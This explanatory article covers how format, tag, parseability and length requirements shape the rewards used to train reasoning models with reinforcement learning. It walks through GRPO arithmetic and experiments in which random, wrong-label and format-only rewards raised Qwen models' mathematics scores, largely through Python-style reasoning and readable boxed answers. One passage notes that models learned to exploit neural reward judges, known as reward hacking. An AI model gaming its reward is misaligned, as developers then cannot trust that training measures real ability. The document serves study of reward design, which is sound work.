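# Side effects of format and structure rewards in reasoning model training

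## How format enters the reward of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. Developers make one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When the score comes from a check that a program can run, usually a comparison of the final answer with a known correct one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. Earlier methods took their reward from a second neural network that predicts human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a rule that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and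 0 otherwise.

A program has to find an answer before it can check it, so the reward nearly always depends on form as well as correctness. The answer must be in a box, or the tags must be closed, or a parser must be able to read the result. These requirements help determine which responses the training reinforces. They became a research subject in 2025, when several groups reported that some models improved on mathematics tests when rewarded for form alone, and even when rewarded at random.

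### One training step

An invented question can carry the whole process: how many positive divisors does 36 have? The reference answer is 9.

The training software places each question inside a prompt template, a fixed text that surrounds every question. The template matters most for a base model, which has only been pretrained on text. Such a model only continues text and may well follow a question with another question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) used a template that describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers, and names the tags to put around the reasoning and the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with a shorter one from the Qwen-Math models, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with no template at all. When a template prescribes the same form that the reward checks, the model is directed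 toward that form by both the prompt and the reward.

The model then writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in total, but this example uses four. An answer checker, which is an ordinary program, searches each rollout for an expression in a LaTeX box such as $\boxed{9}$ and returns 1 if the contents match the reference and 0 otherwise.

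| Rollout | Contents | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Factorises 36 as 2² × 3², multiplies 3 × 3, boxes 9 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Lists the nine divisors, boxes 9 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Forgets the divisor 12, boxes 8 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Lists the nine divisors, ends "so there are 9", no box | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the number that drives learning. An advantage expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. A widely used older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

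$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a reward of 0 becomes −1. Rewards of 10 and 0, or of +1 and −1, would give the same advantages because the calculation removes the scale of the rewards.

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A and B and lowers the probability of those in C and D. Clipping limits how far one update can move any token's probability. The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as the model becoming more like the answers that passed and less like the others.

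Rollout D's mathematics is as good as B's, but it scores zero because it has no box, and its tokens are pushed down as much as those of C, whose count is wrong. With a box, D would have made the rewards 1, 1, 0, 1, and its own advantage would have been about +0.58. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a reward given only at the end of a response makes it hard to assign credit to particular steps. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the list of divisors gets +1 in rollout B and −1 in rollout D. These roughly cancel, which leaves the box as the remaining contrast between B and D.

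If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the version in Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review in *Checking the Checkers* adds a small constant to the denominator. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. Uniform groups are common. In one run described in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this filter removed 60.7% of all groups.

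### Why developers want a fixed format

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and its reward became the pattern for much later work. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For the accuracy reward, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a rule could verify it reliably; for programming problems, the software could run the code against test cases. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in think tags. DeepSeek said the tags mark off the reasoning clearly, which makes it easier to interpret and analyse afterwards. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists a format checker alongside the answer matcher and the code executor in the module that computes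 rule-based rewards.

The format part of the reward is easy to overlook. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* says the reward is based "solely" on the correctness of final predictions, but the section on reward design a few pages later adds a format term.

DeepSeek chose rules over a neural network to judge answers on reasoning tasks. A neural network could have judged answers in any wording, but DeepSeek had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training, which is called reward hacking, and retraining the judge takes computing power. Rules need little computing power and no human labels. Gupta and Joshi observe that researchers also widely assumed rules were hard to game. However, a rule can recognise a correct answer only if it appears where the rule is written to check.

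### Four places where form earns reward

Format can enter the reward through an explicit format term, a tag requirement, a correctness check that requires a parseable answer, or a length limit. Only the explicit format term is obvious from a description of the reward.

Developers who add an explicit format term to the reward have set it at very different strengths. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) adopted DeepSeek's scheme, which gives a format reward of 1 for the prescribed structure and 0 for anything else. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1 to put accuracy first. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives format much more weight. One component of its reward adds 0.5 for each of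 four tags that appears exactly once and deducts 1 for each tag that is missing or duplicated. The tags alone can therefore move the reward by 6 points, from −4 to +2, while an exactly right answer (+3) and a wrong one (−1.5) differ by only 4.5. An answer that the program cannot read scores −2.5, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

The effect of a format reward under GRPO depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose accuracy and format are worth one point each, and four rollouts cover every combination. The correct rollout with tags gets 2, the correct one without tags gets 1, the wrong one with tags gets 1, and the wrong one without tags gets 0. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the untagged right answer and the tagged wrong answer get the same advantage. With weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, the advantages would be +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and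 −1.10, and accuracy would dominate as intended.

Suppose that all four answers are wrong and two of them have the tags. Under either weighting, the advantages are +1 for the two tagged answers and −1 for the other two, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1, apart from a small effect of the constant in the denominator. The same happens when all four answers are right. A low format weight therefore protects accuracy only in groups where accuracy varies. Groups with uniform correctness provide no training signal about mathematics, but they now provide a full-strength signal about format. If roughly 60% of groups are uniform in correctness, that is a large part of the training signal.

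A reward can require tags without a separate format term. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for everything else. They describe this reward as checking only correctness, but their program extracted only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside the tags scored zero. The template told the model to put its answer inside the tags and warned that the final answer would be extracted automatically from a box. The models learned the format early in training, and Hu and colleagues concluded that a separate format reward is unnecessary. That may be good engineering advice, but their description of the reward is incomplete, because a rollout needed the tags to earn anything.

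The arrangement is still in use. In *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, the model boxes its prediction and puts its reasoning between tags so that a program can verify the result. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher version for comparison, in which any response that broke the format rule received −1, even if it gave a correct answer outside the box. Their default setting rewarded correctness and had no format penalty.

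A **parseability check** requires an answer in the right place to also be in a form the program can read. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings of characters may reject one when the reference has the other. One remedy is a more tolerant checker. *Tulu 3* reports that models often ignored the expected layout on MATH, a collection of competition problems, even after seeing worked examples of it. Replacing one extraction rule with a scheme of three sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points without changing the model. *Tulu 3* used the same tolerant logic to compute the training reward for MATH problems.

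Other developers changed the questions. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice and proof problems because their rules could not grade them well. Both choices reduce the number of correct answers that go unrewarded, but they also let the checker's limits affect which problems the model practises on.

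Every training run caps the length of a response. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. When the cap cuts a response off before its answer, the checker has no answer to compare, however good the reasoning was. Some developers also add a penalty. In *Tulu 3*, a response that did not reach its end marker within the limit received −10, compared with 0 for a wrong answer and 10 for a correct one.

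*DAPO* argues that such penalties punish sound reasoning for being long. With cut-off responses left out of the update, the score of its Qwen2.5-32B model on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%, averaged over 32 attempts. The final recipe uses a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer earns +1, so a correct response that ends exactly at the cap receives a total reward of zero.

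A cut-off response may be good reasoning that needed more room, or it may be incoherent text. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of cut-off outputs while training ten base models. The share stayed below 5% for most of them but was high for Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose cut-off responses were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. A length penalty applies equally to both kinds of response, and its effect depends on which kind a model produces.

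### What a rise in accuracy can mean

Most of the experiments measure progress on a few mathematics tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems from the MATH collection. Many studies use the 2023 set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which has 40 problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for strong AMC performers, supplies sets of 30 problems with whole-number answers. One problem is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC and 3.3 on AIME. Liu and colleagues probably used a larger AMC set, because their reported score of 43.4% from a single deterministic pass is impossible with 40 problems but matches 36 out of 83.

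The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. It is very noisy on small tests, because models choose their words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the least stable scores on AIME and AMC. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), single runs of one 70-billion-parameter model on a 30-problem AIME set ranged from 30% to 70%. On a set that size, a three-point gain from one run is one more problem solved, and it may be luck. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 is far too large to be luck.

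Even an accuracy gain well beyond the noise doesn't show what the model has learned, because the same kind of checker scores the model before and after training. A base model that solves 60 of 100 problems but boxes its answer in only 42 of those would score 42%. Training it only to box every answer would raise its score to 60%, even if it solved no more problems than before. Training might instead make a model consistently use a productive way of working that it previously used only in some responses. Or the model might learn to reason better and solve problems it couldn't solve before.

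The answer may be a mixture, and it probably varies between models. The *DAPO* team complained in March 2025 that the companies behind the leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training. Outside researchers therefore work mainly with open models, very often Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Zeng and colleagues caution that Qwen2.5 base models may not be typical, because they already follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of synthetic text in the models' pretraining.

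## Experiments that replace the correctness reward with a false one

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what a correctness reward teaches by replacing it with false rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics, keeping the algorithm and its settings fixed while changing the rule that gives each rollout a 1 or a 0. One rule was a coin toss, and another gave points only for wrong answers. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by more than 20 points under both.

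### Five rewards for one model

The runs used GRPO and questions from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. At each step the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions. Training lasted 300 steps, which took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. The prompt contained instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

The ground-truth reward is the ordinary correctness reward. For the majority-vote reward, the model answered every question 64 times before training, and its most common answer became the label, even if it was wrong. The wrong-label reward used the same kind of vote, but only on questions where the vote was wrong, and a rollout earned 1 for giving that wrong answer. The format reward gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, and the random reward gave 1 to each rollout with probability one half.

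| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | MATH-500 after 300 steps | Gain over 49.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the reference | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the model's own most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | its answer matches a common wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains any non-empty box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

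Of the four substitutes, developers use the format reward most often in real training, and it did worst, 7.6 points behind the random reward.

The wrong-label result has plausible explanations that do not apply to the coin-toss reward. A wrong answer that the model gives often usually comes from some reasoning, and Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces largely correct solutions. According to their slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a few of these labels were variants of the right answer that the extraction program had misjudged. Unlike the other runs, this one also trains only on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

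The format figure has changed between versions of the paper. Nathan Lambert, one of its co-authors, gave it as 19.8 points in May 2025, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. A critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quotes an early abstract that gives 16.4. The table and the detailed results below follow the June 2025 version. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and it appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The revised abstract repeats the gains for ground truth and the coin toss but gives no figure for format.

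Part of the drift may come from the length of training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company's research team, reproduces the older results with a caption that gives the training length as 150 steps. The June version also breaks down results at step 150, where the format-trained model scores 71.4%, 22 points above its start and 8 above its final score. The coin-toss model rose from 65.0% at that step to 70.8% at the end. So the format reward seems to have helped early and then lost some of its effect. But the two versions of the paper give gains of 16.4 and 22.0 points for the same reward at the same step, so a single run is evidently not a precise measurement. Chandak and colleagues also argue that the starting score of 49.4% understates what the untrained model can do, which would make every gain in the table too large.

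### Other models and a newer exam

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss. Outside the Qwen family, the false rewards nearly always failed. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat or declined under the false rewards and improved substantially only with ground truth. Four Llama 3 models from Meta gained little, and some scored lower than before training.

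These failures show that GRPO does not improve every model regardless of the reward. The effect of the coin-toss reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on something already in that model, which Shao and colleagues attribute to pretraining because models from the same family behaved alike.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the Qwen2.5-Math models received their official system prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, while the other models received no system prompt or added instructions. A Llama model trained with the format reward therefore had to box an answer without being asked before the reward could reinforce it. This could explain some of the weak format-reward results outside the Qwen2.5-Math pair, but not why the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models still gained, since they had no prompt either.

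Two published training methods that use very little outside information showed the same pattern. TTRL rewards agreement with the model's majority answer on unlabelled test questions, and One-Shot RL trains on a single worked problem. Both raised the scores of Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for other models. Shao and colleagues list ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly or only from Qwen. They advise testing a new reward on several model families and against a false reward, and the ICML lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends false rewards as standard diagnostic controls.

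A newer test separates the rewards more sharply than MATH-500 does. On AIME 2024, the format, wrong-label and random rewards each added a little over 10 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for ground truth. On AIME 2025, written after the release of every model in the study, ground truth kept a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On these tests, 10 points is three problems, and 4.5 points is between one and two. Shao and colleagues regard AIME differences below about 2 points as possibly meaningless.

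They suggest that the 2025 questions are less similar to Qwen's pretraining data, so a false reward has less existing knowledge to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains on older tests to memorised answers.

### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues read the model's solutions to find out what the false rewards had changed. One MATH-500 problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Qwen2.5-Math-7B begins in prose, then writes a short Python program that applies the distance formula and prints the result. The model has no way to run code, so it predicts the output token by token. It writes 10.816653826391969, which is right to about 14 decimal places, and then gives the correct answer, 3√13.

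Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning, and they detect it by searching each response for the string "python". Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time and responses in prose alone 28.0% of the time. (A table in the paper has 35.0% for prose, but only the 28.0% in its introduction is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

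The model's habit of writing Python probably comes from pretraining on mathematics solutions that used code. Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, but it stopped writing Python when they retold the same problem as a different story.

During training, the share of responses with Python rose to around 90% within 15 steps under every reward except the coin toss, where it took longer but eventually reached 95.6%. Accuracy rose along with the share of Python responses. Under the ground-truth reward, that share later fell as the model's prose solutions improved.

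Shao and colleagues then sorted the 500 test problems by how the model approached each one before and after 150 training steps. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the net gain in correct answers came from problems that the model first attempted in prose and later in Python. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share was 78.7%. The share for each reward can be calculated from the problem counts in the paper, and it varies widely.

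| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Responses with Python at step 150 | Share of the gain from problems that switched from prose to Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
| Wrong label | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

Switching to Python accounted for a larger share of the gain when the reward had less to do with correctness. Under the format reward, the model switched to Python on 152 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. This accounts for 83 of the 110 additional correct answers.

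With the ground-truth reward, the model used Python less at step 150 than before training. Its largest improvement came on 103 problems that it attempted in prose both before training and at step 150, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. The ground-truth and coin-toss runs reached their scores largely in different ways, so the 7.7-point difference between their gains (29.1 and 21.4 points) does not measure how much correct labels add.

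Shao and colleagues interpret the later fall in Python use as a sign that the model learns real knowledge from ground truth. They may be right, but greater accuracy in prose solutions doesn't prove it, because accuracy also rose considerably on problems that the model kept answering in prose under false rewards. Under the wrong-label reward, accuracy on the 46 such problems rose from 43.5% to 82.6%. False rewards gave the model no correct answers to learn from, so some of the improvement in prose must have another cause, such as solutions becoming more focused and reaching a boxed answer.

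The gap between 60.9% and 28.0% doesn't settle the matter either, because the model chooses when to write Python and might choose it for the easier problems. But under the format reward, the problems that the model switched to Python ended with higher accuracy than those it had attempted in Python all along (78.3% against 67.5%). The switched problems were therefore not especially difficult, and something was going wrong with the prose attempts themselves.

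Qwen2.5-7B wrote Python in 92.2% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its prose responses. The wrong-label reward reduced its use of Python, as did the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards. Among rewards that changed the model's approach, 93.9% of the average gain came from problems where it switched from Python to prose. The format reward also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score, but it isn't among the rewards that reduced its use of Python, so that gain needs another explanation.

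A related pattern appears under ordinary correctness rewards. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Qwen2.5-7B model that Zeng and colleagues trained on mathematics. The second model used the more accurate solution methods more often, while on some tasks, including algebra, each method's success rate was about the same in both models. Both models were trained separately from the same base model, so the comparison does not show one model before and after training.

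### Rewarding and forbidding Python

Python use and accuracy rose together, but this shows only a correlation. Shao and colleagues tested whether one causes the other by changing Python use directly. Their simplest method, which needs no training, was to force every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | MATH-500, normal start | MATH-500, forced Python start |
|---|---|---|
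| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, slightly more than the gain from 300 steps of training on the format reward. The drops in other models' scores are consistent with the earlier measurements, in which those models either never wrote Python or wrote it badly. On its own, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model is so sensitive to prompts that even placeholder Latin raised its score.

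In the training version of the test, which needs no change of prompt, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response that contained the string "python" and 0 to the rest, whether or not the mathematics was correct. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained the string. The mathematics scores of the two Qwen2.5-Math models rose at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

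The reverse test used compound rewards, which a response earned only if it satisfied the original rule and did not contain "python". With this ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the ground-truth reward still did. The wrong-label reward improved the model as much on MATH-500 as it had without the ban, but less on AMC and AIME.

Forbidding Python helped OLMo2-7B-SFT. The model had been writing Python in 98.0% of its responses. Its accuracy was 21.0% with Python and 40.0% in prose, and the format and wrong-label rewards had lowered its score. With Python forbidden, the same rewards raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. A format reward can evidently help or harm the same model, depending on which other habit it reinforces.

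Shao and colleagues read the failure of the format reward without Python as support for their hypothesis. It does support it, but the experiment rewards boxed answers and bans Python at the same time. The ban pushes the model out of its better method and into prose, where its accuracy started at 28.0%, and that alone should lower its score. A flat result could mean that boxing answers doesn't help without Python, or that the model lost points by giving up Python and regained some by finishing its answers properly.

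Some evidence suggests the second possibility. Under its standard prompt, the untrained model scored 49.4% and gave a readable answer in 78.9% of responses. If the other 21.1% had been readable and correct just as often, it would have scored 62.6% (49.4 / 0.789), close to the 63.2% it reached after 300 steps of training with the format reward. This assumption is generous, because a response that never reaches an answer has probably gone wrong. Readability alone also can't explain the 71.4% score at step 150. Still, much of the gain from the format reward may come only from the checker being able to find more of the answers.

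When Python was forbidden, the wrong-label reward still worked but the format reward did not. This counts against Shao and colleagues' suggestion that wrong labels may work like a format reward. They reason that a rollout can't match any label until it has produced an answer that the program can extract. Rewarding matches to plausible wrong answers must therefore teach the model something beyond putting its answer in a box.

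### How a reward for boxes can favour Python

The format reward does not mention Python, yet it raised Python use from 65% to 93% of responses in 150 steps. GRPO can produce this increase if responses with Python end in a boxed answer more often than responses in prose.

Suppose that the model writes ten of its 16 rollouts with Python and six in prose, and that nine of the ten and three of the six contain a box. (These numbers are invented.) Twelve rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each boxed response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each unboxed one −1.73. The average advantage is then

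$$\frac{9(0.58) - 1.73}{10} \approx +0.35 \quad\text{with Python,}\qquad \frac{3(0.58) - 3(1.73)}{6} \approx -0.58 \quad\text{in prose.}$$

All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so when a Python solution ends in a boxed answer, the update makes its opening lines more likely along with the box. Over many questions, the reward for boxed answers also trains the model to write Python.

Repetition may explain the difference in box rates, because a response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit never gives a boxed answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in up to about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 and about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues observed that solutions with Python often avoid repetition.

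They also trained models with a reward that gave 0 to any response in which some string occurred more than ten times and 1 to all other responses. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models improved little or not at all, and some got worse. So a reward can shift at least two habits in the Qwen2.5-Math models, writing Python and repeating text, without any information about the right answer. The two habits seem to be connected.

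### Why a coin toss should do nothing

This explanation works for any reward that some kinds of response earn more often than others, but not for the coin-toss reward, which every response is equally likely to earn.

One might think that the coin favours Python simply because most rollouts contain it. In the example above, ten Python rollouts will on average collect five rewards and six prose rollouts only three. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* take up this idea and reject it, because the Python rollouts also collect more of the zeros, and with them the negative advantages. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Since the coin treats all 16 rollouts alike, the expected advantage of each one is zero, whatever it contains:

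$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid \text{content of rollout } i] = 0.$$

Any single group will still have a lopsided result and move the model a little in that direction, but the next group is as likely to push it back. One would expect the model to wander, with some runs ending higher and others lower.

Shao and colleagues varied the probability of a random reward from 0.7 down to 0.001, and each time the model drifted for a while and then improved by 15 to 20 points. Only a probability of exactly zero had no effect, as it must when all rewards are equal. The run at 0.001 is especially hard to explain. With 1,024 rollouts per step, only about one earned a reward. Its advantage was about +3.9, the other 15 in its group got −0.26 each, and the remaining 63 groups contributed nothing. Rewarding a few hundred arbitrarily chosen responses over the whole run was enough to change how the model did mathematics.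 Runs with different random seeds also improved consistently, so luck is not a good explanation.

Something other than the reward must give training its direction. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping does this by favouring responses to which the model already assigns high probability, but they left the exact mechanism to future work. By February 2026, their abstract presented clipping as the central explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which reran the random-reward experiment on the same model, disputes the clipping explanation. Replacing the reward can't settle the disagreement, because all five runs used the same clipping rule. Researchers have to keep the random reward and change the training algorithm instead.

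## Controlled tests of format rewards: alone, added and removed

Shao and colleagues' format reward accepted any non-empty box, even one containing nonsense. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter rule in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. A response earned 1 if SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, could read the contents of its box as mathematics, and 0 otherwise. A boxed 3/2 would pass and a boxed "x +* 2" would fail. Correctness did not affect the reward, so for the question about the divisors of 36, a boxed 8 would earn as much as the correct answer, 9.

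In their main runs, Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using eight rollouts for each of 128 questions per step and a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. They kept these settings fixed while changing the reward, and included an ordinary correctness reward for comparison. One set of runs used 17,000 DeepScaleR problems, and another used the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and an AMC set that, judging by the scores, appears to have 83 problems. Each score comes from a single pass with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

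### The first 15 steps

For about 15 steps, the model improved as fast with the format reward as with the correctness reward. According to Xin and colleagues, about 85% of the total improvement came in those steps. The format-only run then stalled and had gained almost nothing more by step 100. Xin and colleagues say it stalled because an answer has to be readable to be right, but readability alone doesn't make it right. A more mechanical explanation is that under GRPO, when all eight rollouts in a group have a readable box, they all earn 1 and the group no longer changes the model.

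On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stall lowered scores only slightly. The table shows the average of the three test scores after training on DeepScaleR. The last column is the format-only gain divided by the correctness gain.

| Model | Before | Format only | Correctness | Format and length | Format-only share of the correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 87% |
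| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid (Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 44% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B base | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 101% |

The 7B model trained only on the format reward solved ten fewer problems on MATH-500 than the one trained on the correctness reward, two fewer on AMC and the same number on AIME. The Llama-based and Mistral models depended much more on the correctness reward. On MATH-500, the format reward raised Mathstral's score from 51.4% to 52.0%, or three problems, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%. Perhaps Mathstral already gave readable answers to most questions.

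The DeepSeekMath base model, by contrast, rose from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH-500 with the format reward, and to 22.4% with the correctness reward. The format reward contains no information about right answers, so it can hardly have taught the model to solve 132 more problems. The low starting score probably reflects unreadable output far more than weak mathematics.

Xin and colleagues measured readability directly for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling responses at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily. The last column here is the number of correct answers divided by the number of readable ones.

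| Training | Right answers, MATH-500 | Readable answers | Right among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 87.3% | 71% |
| GRPO, format reward | 70.1% | 96.3% | 73% |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 74.0% | 95.0% | 78% |
| Imitation of its own readable responses | 71.3% | 95.0% | 75% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 51.3% | 88.7% | 58% |

If the newly readable answers were right as often as the others, 71% of the time, better readability alone would have raised the format-trained model's score from 61.7% to 68.1%, about three quarters of its actual gain. By the same calculation, readability would account for 5.4 of the correctness-trained model's 12.3-point gain, less than half. This is the same generous assumption used in the estimate for Shao and colleagues' format reward. Even so, the two rewards clearly have different effects. The format reward mainly allows existing answers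 to be counted, while the correctness reward also makes more of them right.

The last two rows come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. Fine-tuning on the model's own readable responses, sampled afresh during training, worked about as well as GRPO with the format reward. The format gain therefore doesn't require negative advantages or comparisons within a group. Fine-tuning on reference solutions left the model ten points worse than no training.

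The table also shows how much the measured gain depends on how the starting model is tested. The untrained 7B model scored 61.7% on MATH-500 with sampling but only 50.8% with greedy decoding, while the trained models scored about the same either way. The gain from the format reward was therefore 8.4 points with sampling and 21.8 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding may trap an untrained model in a loop. Xin and colleagues found a lot of repetition at the start of training, mostly one box after another, which disappeared within about 15 steps. The format and correctness runs improved together during those same steps.

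### Adding a reward for length

To get past the stall, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length. Let $x$ be the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, and let $p$ be the fraction that earns the most. The length reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le p,\\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < x \le 1.\end{cases}$$

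At the default setting of $p = 0.5$, the length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. A readable answer gets 1 more point for its format, whether it is right or wrong, which brings the total to 1.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 2 at half and 0 at the limit. An unreadable answer gets at most 0.

Once every response in a group has a readable boxed answer, the format reward no longer distinguishes between them, but their lengths still differ, so the length reward keeps producing nonzero advantages. Responses became shorter under every reward during the first 30 steps. Between steps 30 and 100, the format-and-length model's responses grew again by 14.0% on average, and its accuracy also rose. Its final average across the three tests was 56.8, which is 3.8 points above the model trained with the correctness reward. When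 the tests are pooled so that each problem counts equally, the lead shrinks to 2.4 points, with 444 of 613 problems solved against 429.

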